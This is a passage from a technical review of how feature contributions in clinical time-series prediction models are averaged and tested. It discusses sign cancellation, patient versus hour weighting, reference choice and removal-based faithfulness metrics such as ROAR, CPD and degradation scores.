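| Mean of absolute values (M) | 0.8 | 0.2 | A |

A moves the log-odds four times as far as B at every hour, yet its score under the I-RNN's formula is 0. If B also contributes 0.2 for all other patients, deleting B and adding 0.2 to the model's constant would leave every prediction unchanged.

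The output bias included in every I-RNN contribution also distorts the ranking. With a bias of −0.1, feature A would average −0.1 and feature B +0.1, so both would score 0.1.

The published ranking may have lost little to cancellation, because each patient's window on the intervention task lasts only six hours and most features probably keep their sign for that long. The paper does not report the mean of absolute values for comparison. The quantity being ranked is also unclear, because the figure's axis is labeled "mean(|hidden state|)", which would leave out the output weights. A feature with a state of 0.8 and a weight of 0.1 contributes only 0.08, while one with a state of 0.3 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 0.45, but a ranking by states would place the first feature higher.

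The I-RNN's feature ranking resembles XGBoost's less than Rahman and colleagues suggest. The rank correlation between the two is only 0.17 (identical rankings would have 1). Systolic pressure is third in both, but haemoglobin is first for the I-RNN and 17th of 21 for XGBoost, and base excess is seventh for the I-RNN and last for XGBoost. Part of the difference is harmless, since XGBoost ranks haematocrit first, and haematocrit carries nearly the same information as haemoglobin. Rahman and colleagues expected some differences because the I-RNN gives old measurements less weight. Another reason could be that they averaged contributions differently for the two models, using absolute SHAP values for XGBoost.

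### Measuring cancellation

A simple ratio shows how much of a feature's effect an average has lost for one patient:

$$K = 1 - \frac{\bigl|\sum_t c_t\bigr|}{\sum_t |c_t|}.$$

For feature A, this is 1 − 0/3.2 = 1, which means complete cancellation. For feature B, it is 1 − 0.8/0.8 = 0.

Contributions can also cancel between patients. The quantity 1 − R/M measures cancellation over time within patients, and 1 − |S|/R measures cancellation between them. For example, if age, which stays the same during a hospital stay, contributes +0.5 for the older half of the patients and −0.5 for the younger half, then M and R are both 0.5 and S is 0, so the contributions cancel completely between patients but not at all over time.

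Positive and negative SHAP values normally cancel between patients. *$\phi$-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that in an additive model with independent features, each SHAP value is the feature's term minus that term's average over the population. The signed mean over the same population is therefore 0 for every feature, however strongly the model uses it. Nonzero signed means mostly reflect differences between the explained patients and the reference population.

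Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, use averaged contributions to decide which channels of a time series to keep. For each sample, they average each channel's signed contributions over time. They then average the results over samples twice, taking the absolute value once before averaging and once after, and keep only the channels that rank high on both averages. This is meant to mark down channels that sometimes support the prediction and sometimes oppose it.

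Feature A would score 0 on both lists, because its contributions have already cancelled over time. In a risk model, the rule would also drop age in the example above. Mixed signs are less of a problem in the original setting, where contributions count towards whichever class the model predicts, so a young patient's age would support a prediction of survival. Serramazza and colleagues report that models trained with 80–90% of the data removed were about as accurate as models trained on all of it. This is good evidence that the kept channels are enough for a new model, but it does not show that the model they explained ignored the other channels.

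### Different patients in one average

Averages also depend on the mix of patients, so the same model can rank features differently at two hospitals. Suppose lactate contributes 1.0 for patients with sepsis and 0.1 for everyone else, while temperature contributes 0.3 for all patients. At a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, lactate averages 0.19 and ranks below temperature. Lactate ranks above temperature at a hospital where 40% have sepsis, because its average rises to 0.46.

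The reference population can mislead in a similar way. *VARSHAP* (2025) warns that contributions measured against a whole population may reflect average effects and misrepresent subgroups of patients. For example, nearly everyone on a dialysis ward has high creatinine. Compared with the whole hospital, creatinine might contribute about +1.0 for each of them and rank first on the ward, although it does little to distinguish them from each other. With a reference from the ward, most of these contributions would be close to 0. The hospital-wide reference is right for explaining why the ward's risks are high, but differences in risk between its patients should be explained using the ward's own reference.

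### Patients, hours and measurements

The formulas above give each patient equal weight. A program that pools all time steps instead gives each hour equal weight:

$$P^d = \frac{\sum_i\sum_t c_{i,t}^d}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

If a feature contributes 0.9 throughout one patient's 10-hour stay and 0.1 throughout another's 90-hour stay, its average contribution is 0.5 when each patient counts equally and 0.18 when each hour counts equally. The first average is the expected contribution for a randomly chosen patient, and the second is for a randomly chosen prediction.

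The difference can be much larger in real hospitals. In *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma*, Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues (2026) studied 9,496 injured patients in Denmark whose stays averaged 7.6 days, with a standard deviation of 21.5 days. If contributions were averaged over every hour of such stays, each hour would come from a stay of about 68 days on average, and a few very long stays would dominate the ranking.

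Time steps are not always an hour apart, so an average over time steps can give some hours more weight than others. In the I-RNN's data, a time step is any moment when staff recorded at least one measurement. If a patient has one time step in a quiet hour, with a contribution of 0.1, and nine in a crisis hour, each with a contribution of 0.9, the average over time steps is 0.82, while the average over the two hours is 0.5. The trauma model's time bins get wider as the stay goes on, so an average over bins gives the early hours extra weight.

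Padding can also distort the average. Networks usually process records in batches, and programmers pad the short records with zeros so that all records in a batch have equal length. Rahman and colleagues do this, but their formula does not show whether T includes the padding. On PhysioNet 2012, they allowed up to 150 time steps, and the average record had 74. For a record of 74 steps, if a program divided by 150 and the padded steps contributed nothing, a true average of 0.60 would shrink to about 0.30. But the padded steps may well contribute something, because a standardised value of zero means "average", and a recurrent network still carries its state from the last real measurement.

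Millarch and colleagues avoid this problem. Their model is a transformer, a network that uses attention to combine time steps, and it predicts death within 30 days of the injury. They set the SHAP values of padded positions to zero and then average absolute values over measured positions only. With $m_{i,t}^d$ equal to 1 where a measurement exists and 0 elsewhere, the score is

$$Q^d = \frac{\sum_i\sum_t m_{i,t}^d\,\bigl|c_{i,t}^d\bigr|}{\sum_i\sum_t m_{i,t}^d}.$$

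This allows a fairer comparison between a test that staff run twice a day and a vital sign that a monitor records constantly. But Q is the average importance of one measurement, not the feature's total importance. Suppose a patient has four lactate results that contribute 0.05 each and 200 heart rate readings that contribute 0.01 each. Lactate's Q is five times heart rate's, but heart rate's total contribution is 2.0, ten times lactate's 0.2.

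Millarch and colleagues conclude that fixed patient characteristics, above all age and other illnesses, contributed most to the predictions. One hour after first contact, the reported contribution was 0.171 for age and 0.0484 for the Glasgow Coma Score, a measure of consciousness. These numbers are not comparable because age has a single value per patient, so 0.171 is its whole contribution, while 0.0484 is the contribution of a single coma score measurement. Four such measurements would contribute about 0.19 in total, more than age's contribution.

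The paper also reports that each measurement of the changing features mattered less as the stay went on. This could happen even if the model relied on those features just as much. If the vital signs' total score stays at 1.0 while the number of measurements grows from 10 to 100, the average score per measurement falls from 0.10 to 0.01.

Leaving out unmeasured positions can also hide the effect of missing values on the prediction. The trauma model receives an indicator of which values exist, so it can learn that a patient without lactate tests is probably not badly hurt. For drugs, the score covers only the periods when staff gave them, although receiving no infusions may also lower the predicted risk.

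### Averages that change over time

Instead of one average for the whole stay, researchers can compute one for each hour, but they have to choose where the clock starts. Suppose three patients die at hours 12, 36 and 60, and lactate contributes 1.0 in each patient's last six hours and nothing before that. Counting back from death, the average is 0 until six hours before and then 1.0. Counting forward from admission gives a different picture:

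| Hours since admission | Patients still in hospital | Average contribution of lactate |
|---|---|---|
| 7–12 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 31–36 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 55–60 | 1 | 1.00 |

In between, the average is 0. All three patients have the same pattern, but a reader of this table might conclude that lactate matters more the longer a patient stays. The peaks grow only because the other patients have left.

Counting back from the event shows deterioration more clearly, but nobody at the bedside knows when the event will happen. Survivors also have no death to count back from, so researchers must choose another end point for them. Rahman and colleagues use the six hours before the intervention for unstable patients and a random six hours for stable ones. Their averages therefore compare the worst hours of one group with ordinary hours of the other, which is reasonable for training an alarm but doesn't describe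 a typical day on the ward. Millarch and colleagues cut off the end of the record for patients who died, removing 10% of the record for the shortest stays and 2% for the longest, so that the model would not learn from the signs of dying. They remove only the last hour and a half of a 30-hour stay, so their averages still include most of the final hours.

The trauma study measures time from first contact and explains the same model at successively later times, hiding all data recorded after each one. Since the model doesn't change, retraining cannot explain a change in the averages. But each average includes only the patients still in hospital at that time. The average contribution of age rises from 0.171 after one hour to 0.465 after 14 days, and the change in patients alone could produce a rise like this. Suppose age contributes 0.10 for patients who go home early and 0.46 for those who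 stay at least two weeks. If the long-stay patients make up 20% of the group at the start, the average is 0.17 after one hour and 0.46 after 14 days, even though no patient's contribution has changed.

The published averages don't show how much of the rise comes from a change in which patients are included. Millarch and colleagues recognise this problem for accuracy and report AUROC both for all patients and for those still in hospital. After the first week, it was 0.957 to 0.962 for all patients and only 0.905 to 0.921 for those who remained. A similar check for the contributions would be to compute the average at one hour for only the patients who are still in hospital on day 14. If that average is already near 0.46, the apparent rise comes from the change in patients.

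### Separate models for 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours

In *Explainable machine learning for predicting ICU mortality in myocardial infarction patients*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) trained four XGBoost models on data from 26,218 heart-attack patients in eICU, 12% of whom died. Each model used the mean and standard deviation of every measurement from admission until 6, 12, 18 or 24 hours before the event. They computed SHAP values separately for each model and compared the feature rankings. Closer to death, mechanical ventilation ranked lower relative to high lactate, low albumin and low systolic pressure, and glucose ranked higher. They suggest that hospitals could adapt their monitoring accordingly.

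The pattern is plausible, since acute changes should matter more as death approaches. But four things change between the 24-hour and the 6-hour ranking:

- The model is different, with its own training and settings.
- The data cover 18 more hours of each stay.
- The patients differ, because the 24-hour model needs stays of at least 24 hours and the 6-hour model accepts shorter ones.
- The other features change too. Ventilation can fall in the ranking with exactly the same average as before if lactate and albumin overtake it.

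Researchers can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data by running each model on the other's data, with the same patients in both datasets. This works here because all the models use summaries of the same measurements. Suppose lactate's mean absolute contribution is 0.20 for the 24-hour model and 0.50 for the 6-hour model, each on its own data. If the contribution is 0.30 when the 24-hour model is run on the 6-hour data, then 0.10 of the increase comes from the patients' changed values and 0.20 from the change of model. The split can differ if researchers start with the 6-hour model, so they should report both versions.

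Each input summarises everything since admission, so even with a single model, the 6-hour ranking would not describe the patient's condition at that hour. A sharp rise in lactate during the last few hours of a five-day stay would barely change the mean.

Mesinovic and colleagues tested their ranking by adding columns of random noise to the data, and the top features stayed the same. This is evidence that the ranking is stable, but it does not address the comparison between the four models.

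### Noise and the position of zero

Absolute values prevent cancellation, but they also prevent random errors from averaging out. Suppose a model does not use a feature at all, and a sampling method gives it contributions with random errors of standard deviation σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the mean absolute contribution is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma.$$

With σ = 0.5, the unused feature scores 0.40 and ranks above a feature whose contribution is exactly 0.3 for every patient. Adding more patients does not correct this, because the average converges to 0.40 instead of 0.

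The I-RNN's formula does better here because it averages first. Over 25 hours with independent errors, this reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.1 and lowers the unused feature's score to 0.08. But the I-RNN's contributions come directly from the model and have no sampling errors to remove, so for that network the formula brings the risk of cancellation without this benefit.

For sampling methods, a better remedy is to compute every contribution twice with different random numbers, multiply each pair of results, and average the products. If the errors in the two runs are independent, they average out, leaving the square of the true contribution. The square root of the average is then about 0 for the unused feature and 0.3 for the other.

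The choice of reference value also affects averages of absolute contributions. In the logistic regression from the first section, each heartbeat per minute in the last hour adds 0.02 to the log-odds. With a reference value of 80, two patients with heart rates of 70 and 90 get contributions of −0.2 and +0.2, so the mean absolute contribution is 0.2. With a reference value of 60, they get +0.2 and +0.6, and the mean is 0.4, so heart rate appears twice as important even though the model and the patients are the same.

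The standard deviation of the contributions is 0.2 in both cases, because moving the reference adds the same amount to every patient's contribution. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends the variance, the square of the standard deviation, for a related reason. In the function $\cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2)$, the contribution of $x_1$ is 0 at $x_1 = 1/4$, even though the function depends on $x_1$. A variance above 0 shows that the contribution changes from one input to another. The variance is correctly 0 for a feature that contributes 0.2 for every patient at every hour. In models with interactions, though, changing the reference can shift patients' contributions by different amounts and so change the standard deviation.

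### When a small average justifies dropping a feature

Hospitals would like to know which measurements a model could do without, but a ranking of features by average contribution can mislead them. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a model's predictions can clearly depend on a feature even when its SHAP value is exactly 0 for every patient, so that the zero average does not come from positive and negative values cancelling.

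Their example is a function on a ring of data points, but a smaller one shows how this happens. Suppose a hospital uses three drugs equally often. Patients on the general ward get drug 1 or drug 2, and patients in intensive care always get drug 3. A model gives these log-odds, including some for combinations that never occur:

| | Drug 1 | Drug 2 | Drug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ward | −1 | +1 | 0 (never occurs) |
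| Intensive care | +5 (never occurs) | −5 (never occurs) | 0 |

The average prediction is 0. For a ward patient on drug 1, the usual version of SHAP considers two orders:

1. If the drug comes first, the software keeps drug 1 and draws the location from all patients, two thirds of whom are on the ward. The average is ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 5 = +1, so the drug gets +1.
2. If the location comes first, the software keeps the ward and draws the drug from all patients. The average is 0. Adding drug 1 then changes it to −1, so the drug gets −1.

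The mean of the two is 0. The same happens with opposite signs for drug 2, and drug 3 contributes 0 in both orders. The drug therefore ranks last, with an average contribution of 0, although it is the only difference between a ward patient at 27% risk and one at 73%. SHAP attributes the whole effect to location, −1 for one patient and +1 for the other, even though both are on the same ward.

The +5 and −5 cause the problem, because SHAP runs the model on combinations that never occur, and the model's output there can hide what it does for real patients. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose their function with the help of an optimisation program. An ordinary clinical model is unlikely to produce exact zeros, but its outputs are still arbitrary for combinations absent from its training data.

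As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. The shuffled table then contains intensive-care patients on drugs 1 and 2, whose drug contributions are +3 and −3, so the mean absolute contribution rises from 0 to 0.67. The authors prove that if a feature's SHAP value is 0 for every combination of values that shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on that feature across those combinations.

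For averages that are small but not 0, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose a model has d inputs and outputs a probability, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on shuffled data is at most ε. Then there is a function g that does not use the feature and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-g(x))^2\bigr] < d^2\varepsilon,$$

where the expectation is also over shuffled data. With 21 inputs, guaranteeing a typical error below 10 percentage points requires an ε of about 0.00002. With the 432 cells of an hourly table like the one in the first section, it requires about 0.00000005. Few real features will have averages that small, so in practice the theorem rarely permits dropping anything. They also prove a version for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error.

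Shuffling every cell separately also produces unrealistic time series, such as a patient whose blood pressure jumps from 60 to 180 and back within three hours. A feature can get a large average contribution because of how the model behaves on these records and still be unnecessary for real patients. The method is therefore better at showing that a feature is safe to drop than at showing that a hospital needs it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves say that other methods are better for choosing features.

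In the heart-attack study, which used an ordinary ranking, Mesinovic and colleagues kept only the eight features with the highest SHAP values and retrained the model. For predictions six hours ahead, the AUROC on eICU fell from 0.920 to 0.862, so the lower-ranked features mattered together, even if each had a small average contribution. Average precision, which depends more on how well the model identifies the patients who die, rose from 0.688 to 0.747 at six hours but fell from 0.630 to 0.592 at 24 hours. They chose the eight features using the same test patients, which probably inflates the smaller model's results somewhat.

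A correct measure of importance may still be the wrong one for deciding whether to drop a measurement. Sarpong and Commey describe SAGE, which divides a model's predictive performance, rather than its output, among the features. A feature that moves predictions a lot without improving them can have a large mean absolute SHAP value and a SAGE score near 0. Sarpong and Commey also cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the properties of Shapley values do not by themselves make a score suitable for selecting features. Someone who wants to drop a measurement should remove it, retrain the model and compare the predictions as well as the accuracy. Millarch and colleagues likewise call for removal experiments before anyone uses their ranking to exclude inputs.

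### What to report instead of one average

Three features can have the same mean absolute contribution but matter in different ways. The table adds age to the earlier example of lactate and temperature, with one prediction for each of the 100 patients.

| Feature | Mean absolute | Signed mean | Standard deviation | Patients above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate: +2.0 for 5 patients, 0 for the rest | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.44 | 5% |
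| Temperature: +0.1 for everyone | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Age: +0.1 for half, −0.1 for half | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0% |

A hospital that dropped lactate because of its low average would lose a contribution of 2.0 for five patients, who may be the patients the model is meant to help. Papers should therefore report at least these four columns. When each patient has several predictions, papers should also report the two cancellation ratios, because a reader who sees only R cannot tell a feature that contributes nothing from one whose contribution swings between +0.8 and −0.8.

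The signed mean of a feature's contributions should not be read as its direction of effect. Kim, Choi and colleagues prove that a feature can be important without having any overall direction. For example, in the model $f = (x_1^2 - 1) + 0.5\,x_2$, the inputs are independent and standard normal, and $x_1$ is body temperature, which is dangerous at both extremes. Temperature has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.97, compared with 0.40 for $x_2$, but the best-fitting straight line through its effect is flat.

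They propose printing the slope of such a line next to each feature's importance, with a confidence interval and the share of the model's variation that the lines together explain. In this example the share is only 11%, so the slopes should not be taken as a description of the model. A risk curve is better for the top few features because it would show the U shape directly. The plus and minus signs that Mesinovic and colleagues print next to their features have the same limitation as the slope, because a single sign cannot describe a U shape.

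Researchers should also report the reference values, whether patients or hours have equal weight, how they treated padded and filled cells, and what counts as time zero. If the ranking changes over time, they should give the number of patients at each time point and a second ranking for a fixed group of patients. Important subgroups, such as patients with sepsis, should have their own columns.

Finally, confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole patients, not individual hours. A patient's measurements are similar from one hour to the next, so 100 hours from one stay contain much less information than one hour from each of 100 stays. Resampling hours therefore makes the intervals too narrow. The trauma study computed its SHAP values on at most 500 patients at a time. At the death rate in its test data, a random sample of that size would include about 18 patients who died,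 so an average for that group would be quite uncertain even if it included thousands of measurements.

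## Tests that remove or replace inputs

A contribution implies something about what the model would predict without the input, so researchers can check it by taking the input away and running the model again. A typical removal test goes like this:

1. Rank the cells of a patient's table by the size of their contributions.
2. Replace the K highest-ranked cells according to a masking rule, for example with the population mean or the last earlier value.
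3. Run the model on the altered table and record how much the prediction changes.
4. Do the same with K randomly chosen cells, several times.
5. Repeat for many patients, and compare the average change for the explanation's ranking with that for the random ones.

Three measures describe the change. Let $x_k$ be the table without its k highest-ranked cells, and $x^{K}$ the table with only the K highest-ranked cells left in place. Then

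$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_K), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x^{K}),$$

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_k)\bigr].$$

AOPC is the area over the perturbation curve, which plots the prediction against the number of removed cells. If the top-ranked cells raise the prediction, a faithful ranking has high comprehensiveness, high AOPC and sufficiency near 0.

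The invented patient from the first section has twelve cells and a risk of 48%, or log-odds of −0.08. The three largest contributions all come from hour 4: systolic pressure (0.90), lactate (0.80) and heart rate (0.60). Returning these three cells to their reference values lowers the risk to 8% and the log-odds by 2.30, which is the comprehensiveness. Keeping only these three gives log-odds of −0.14, so the sufficiency is 0.06. Replacing three random cells would lower the log-odds by 0.59 on average. AOPC also depends on the order in which the cells are replaced. It is 1.63 from the largest contribution to the smallest and 1.43 in reverse, while comprehensiveness is the same in both cases.

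A random ranking is easy to beat. A program that lists the last hour's measurements first, without running the model, picks the same three cells and gets the same 2.30. Listing the most abnormal values first would probably also do well on many clinical models. Researchers should include such rankings in the comparison, because there is little evidence that an explanation reflects the model if it scores no better than they do.

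Some studies record the fall in AUROC instead of the change in prediction. AUROC depends on the patients' real outcomes, but the test should concern only the model. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING* that if a model has learned a misleading pattern, removing the inputs it relies on can improve its performance. A faithful explanation would then fail the test.

### Removing one reading removes very little

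Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 62 mmHg at one hour and 61 at the next, and a researcher deletes the 61. Forward filling replaces it with 62. If the model adds 0.03 to the log-odds for every mmHg below a reference value of 80, the 61 contributes 0.57, but deleting it changes the log-odds by only 0.03. The test makes the reading look unimportant even though the stated contribution is exact.

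For this reason, Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced all later readings of the same feature as well when they tested FIT. Leung and colleagues call this masking rule END and compare it with two others:

- END carries the last value before the removed reading forward to the end of the record.
- STD carries it forward only until the real values differ from the removed reading by more than one standard deviation.
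- STD-BAL applies STD to one reading after another, in order of rank, until it has replaced a fixed number of cells.

Suppose the pressures are 62, 61, 60, 63, 85 and 84, with a standard deviation of 15, and the explanation ranks the 61 first. END replaces everything from the 61 onwards with 62, including the recovery to 85. STD stops after replacing 61, 60 and 63.

END favours explanations that point to early hours, because in a 48-hour record, removing a reading at hour 2 replaces 47 cells, while removing one at hour 47 replaces only two. Leung and colleagues removed each patient's 50 top-ranked readings from the input to a MIMIC-III mortality model with an AUROC of 0.81. Under END, the AUROC fell by 0.099 when WinIT ranked the readings, 0.082 for Dynamask, 0.073 for FIT and 0.020 for integrated gradients, which mostly picks recent hours. Under STD, it fell by 0.076 for WinIT. WinIT came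 first under all three rules, but the gradient methods' ranks relative to FIT and occlusion changed, so Leung and colleagues recommend reporting results under several rules.

WinIT's lead under END is partly to be expected, because WinIT also scores a reading by replacing the feature from that hour on. Integrated gradients focus on recent hours, which may be correct. Leung and colleagues suspect that this happens because gradients shrink as they pass back through a recurrent network, but tiny gradients for the early hours also mean that small changes to those hours barely affect the network's output.

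The fall in AUROC also varies between studies. Tonekaboni and colleagues reported a fall of 0.133 for FIT, while Leung and colleagues found a fall of 0.073 with the same masking rule and data preparation. A fall in AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without results for other rankings on the same trained network.

### Inputs unlike any patient

Forward filling produces a table that a hospital could have recorded, but replacing fifty scattered cells with the population mean may make a patient's blood pressure jump from 60 to 85 and back every other hour. The network was not trained on such records, so a large change in its prediction may come from the jumps rather than the missing information.

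ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed for image models in 2019, trains a new model on records without the top-ranked inputs, so that the altered records are normal for the model being tested. However, the explanation describes the original model. Suppose the original network uses haemoglobin and ignores haematocrit, and a faithful explanation ranks haemoglobin first. Without haemoglobin, the new network learns to use haematocrit and loses almost no accuracy, so ROAR gives the faithful explanation a bad score.

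Which inputs are removed can also reveal the outcome. If an explanation ranks lactate first for patients the model predicts will die and heart rate first for everyone else, the new network can predict death from which of the two is missing. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because it trains a new model for each explanation method and each share of removed inputs. Comparing ten methods at five levels of removal takes 50 models, before any repeats with different random seeds.

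Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, need only one extra model. Their models predict what a user will do next from the list of videos or films the user has watched, so the data are not clinical. Model A is trained normally and supplies the contributions. Model B has the same architecture, but during its training the software blanks each input step with a probability of 5%, so B learns to handle missing steps.

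The test sorts the steps into 20 groups by contribution, then blanks one group at a time and records model B's average predicted probability. The score is the correlation, across the groups, between average contribution and that probability. A score of −1 is ideal, because blanking the steps with the highest contributions should lower the prediction most. On short-video data with 100 steps per user, integrated gradients scored −0.972 and random contributions −0.071. The attention weights of a standard transformer scored +0.930, so blanking the most heavily weighted steps lowered the prediction least.

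The dual-model test shares ROAR's main weakness, which Pandey and colleagues do not discuss. The contributions describe model A, but the test measures the reactions of model B, which may have learned to use other inputs. A hospital could avoid this mismatch by using model B on the ward and explaining that model, provided it predicts as well as A. The blanked inputs may still be unusual for B, because B was trained with random gaps, while the test blanks the most important steps together. Each of the 20 groups also averages over all test users, so even a score near −1 is little evidence about the explanation for any one user.

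A third approach keeps the original model and makes the replacements more realistic. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions from heartbeats on an electrocardiogram. It divides each beat into its medically named parts, such as the QRS complex (the spike when the ventricles contract), and gives each part a contribution in log-odds. To remove a part, it uses a generator to draw a plausible new shape in its place. The paper scores every explanation method twice, once with these realistic replacements and once with cruder ones that can look unlike any real signal. The score is the rank correlation between the importance of each part and the change in the model's output when that part is removed.

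| Method | Simulated data, realistic | Simulated data, crude | Heartbeats, realistic | Heartbeats, crude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| WindowSHAP (dynamic) | −0.268 | 0.553 | 0.646 | 0.517 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 |

WindowSHAP computes Shapley values for stretches of time. On the simulated data, the two kinds of replacement lead to opposite conclusions. Each method does well when the test removes inputs roughly as the method does, and Menadjiev and colleagues report both scores to show this. They also claim that GRAIL performs best on real data under the kind of replacement the other methods use. Their heartbeat results do not support this claim, because eight of the twelve other methods score above GRAIL's 0.374.

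As in the DeltaSHAP comparison, a low score may mean only that the method and the test use different references. A test with the same reference as the method checks whether the contribution is correct, and a second test with another masking rule checks whether the conclusion still holds when removed values are replaced differently. For an hourly table of vital signs, forward filling and the population mean would be a reasonable pair.

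The quality of realistic replacements depends on the generator. Menadjiev and colleagues checked how often real values fell below the levels their generator predicted, and at the worst point the share differed from the predicted one by 23 to 40 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The samples in the table above were also small, with 100 heartbeats and 30 simulated series. GRAIL works best when experts have marked the parts of the signal, which is natural for a heartbeat but not for two days of lactate results.

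### Effects that cancel

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.6. Removing the top-ranked cell lowers it to 0.3, and removing the next one raises it back to 0.6. Comprehensiveness for the two cells is 0, as if neither mattered, but the absolute step changes sum to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

The cumulative prediction difference (CPD) score from the DeltaSHAP study adds up such step changes. Jang and colleagues introduced it together with cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), which removes the lowest-ranked cells first, so a faithful explanation should score low. Both metrics rank cells by the absolute size of their contributions and add the changes in all of the model's output probabilities. If a model has one output for death and another for survival, every change counts twice, and the example scores 1.2.

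Ranking the same integrated-gradients contributions in two ways shows the effect of cancellation for a MIMIC-III mortality model. One ranking uses size and ignores the sign, while the other uses signed value, so that the removed cells all push the prediction in the same direction. After 10% of the cells were removed, the model still predicted the same outcome for 97.4% of patients with the ranking by size and 85.5% with the signed ranking, so the signed ranking looks much better on the usual measure. The ranking by size looks better on CPD over 50 cells, with 0.342 against 0.248.

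The choice of test can reverse a comparison between methods. The table combines results from Leung and colleagues and from Jang and colleagues, who both explained a GRU that predicts death on MIMIC-III. CPD and the AUROC test both remove 50 readings per patient, while comprehensiveness removes 20% of the cells.

| Method | Fall in AUROC (END) | CPD (zeros) | Comprehensiveness (zeros) |
|---|---|---|---|
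| WinIT | 0.099 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Dynamask | 0.082 | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| FIT | 0.073 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.020 | 0.342 | 0.001 |
| Extrmask | not tested | 0.204 | 0.234 |
| TIMING | not tested | 0.366 | 0.004 |

Extrmask is similar to Dynamask but also learns the replacement values. WinIT scores much better than integrated gradients in the first column but much worse in the second. The two groups trained their own networks, but the differences between their tests matter more. END replaces a feature's values from the chosen hour onwards with an earlier value. The CPD test sets single cells to zero, which is also the reference for integrated gradients and TIMING. When Jang and colleagues replaced removed cells with averages instead of zeros, the CPD of integrated gradients fell from 0.342 to 0.172.

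When CPD is calculated from probabilities, it can depend on the order in which equally important cells are removed. Take a patient with log-odds of 0 and four contributions of +2, +2, −2 and −2 in an additive model. Removing positive and negative cells alternately, starting with a positive one, moves the probability back and forth between 0.50 and 0.12, and the absolute changes sum to 1.52. Removing both positive cells first moves the probability to 0.12, then to 0.02, and back the same way, and the sum is only 0.96, although the contributions are equally faithful in both cases. Jang and colleagues warn against using signs to arrange the cells in an order that inflates the score. Using log-odds instead would remove the problem in this example, because the absolute changes sum to 8 in any order.

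#### TIMING's contributions

TIMING is also the name of their explanation method, a variant of integrated gradients. The ordinary version scales the whole table from zero up to the patient's values at once. The network therefore never receives, for example, the patient's real early blood pressures together with a changed later one. TIMING keeps random stretches of the table at their real values and moves only the rest. With a mask M that is 1 for cells that move and 0 for cells that stay, the contribution of feature d at time t is

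$$\phi_{t,d} = \mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\,x_{t,d}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(\alpha\, M\odot x + (1-M)\odot x\bigr)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha \;\Big|\; M_{t,d}=1\right],$$

where ⊙ multiplies cell by cell. To save time, the software draws a new mask at each step along the path instead of repeating the whole calculation for every mask.

The term $1.2\,u\,v^2$ from the first section shows how TIMING differs from integrated gradients. When falling blood pressure u and rising heart rate v are both 1, integrated gradients give 0.4 to blood pressure and 0.8 to heart rate. If only one input moves while the other stays at its real value, the moving input gets the full 1.2, as with occlusion. If each input is equally likely to move alone or with the other, TIMING averages the two results, giving 0.8 to blood pressure and 1.0 to heart rate. These add up to 1.8, although the term adds only 1.2 to the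 log-odds. TIMING therefore does not satisfy completeness, and a ward display could not present its contributions as parts of the predicted risk.

On MIMIC-III, TIMING scores only slightly higher than integrated gradients. Its CPD is 0.366, compared with 0.342 for integrated gradients, each with a standard error of 0.021. When averages replace the removed cells, the scores are 0.177 for TIMING and 0.172 for integrated gradients. The evidence that cancellation distorts the older tests is stronger than the evidence that TIMING explains this model better.

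Jang and colleagues also judge the contributions of blood pressure sensible for some patients whose survival the model predicted correctly, because research links lower pressure to better health. But in intensive care, low pressure is usually a danger sign. A researcher can find medical support for a contribution in either direction, which is another reason not to treat plausibility as a test.

### Different scores for different predictions

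A removal test may work for patients whom the model expects to die and hardly at all for those it expects to survive. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found differences of this kind on four non-medical datasets. They used the degradation score, which compares removal from the top of the ranking with removal from the bottom:

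$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl[p(\text{k lowest-ranked removed}) - p(\text{k highest-ranked removed})\bigr],$$

where p is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. A faithful ranking should score well above 0, because removing the lowest-ranked inputs should leave p high. They also computed an adjusted score, which for two classes subtracts half the difference between the class averages.

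On the FordA dataset, occlusion with zeros as replacements scored 0.205 for the InceptionTime network, but the adjusted score was −0.001. The sample was balanced between the two classes, so the average scores must have been about 0.41 for one class and 0 for the other. On the Wafer dataset, the adjustment lowered the score for the same combination from 0.278 to 0.016. The masking rules with the highest overall scores often had the largest differences between classes.

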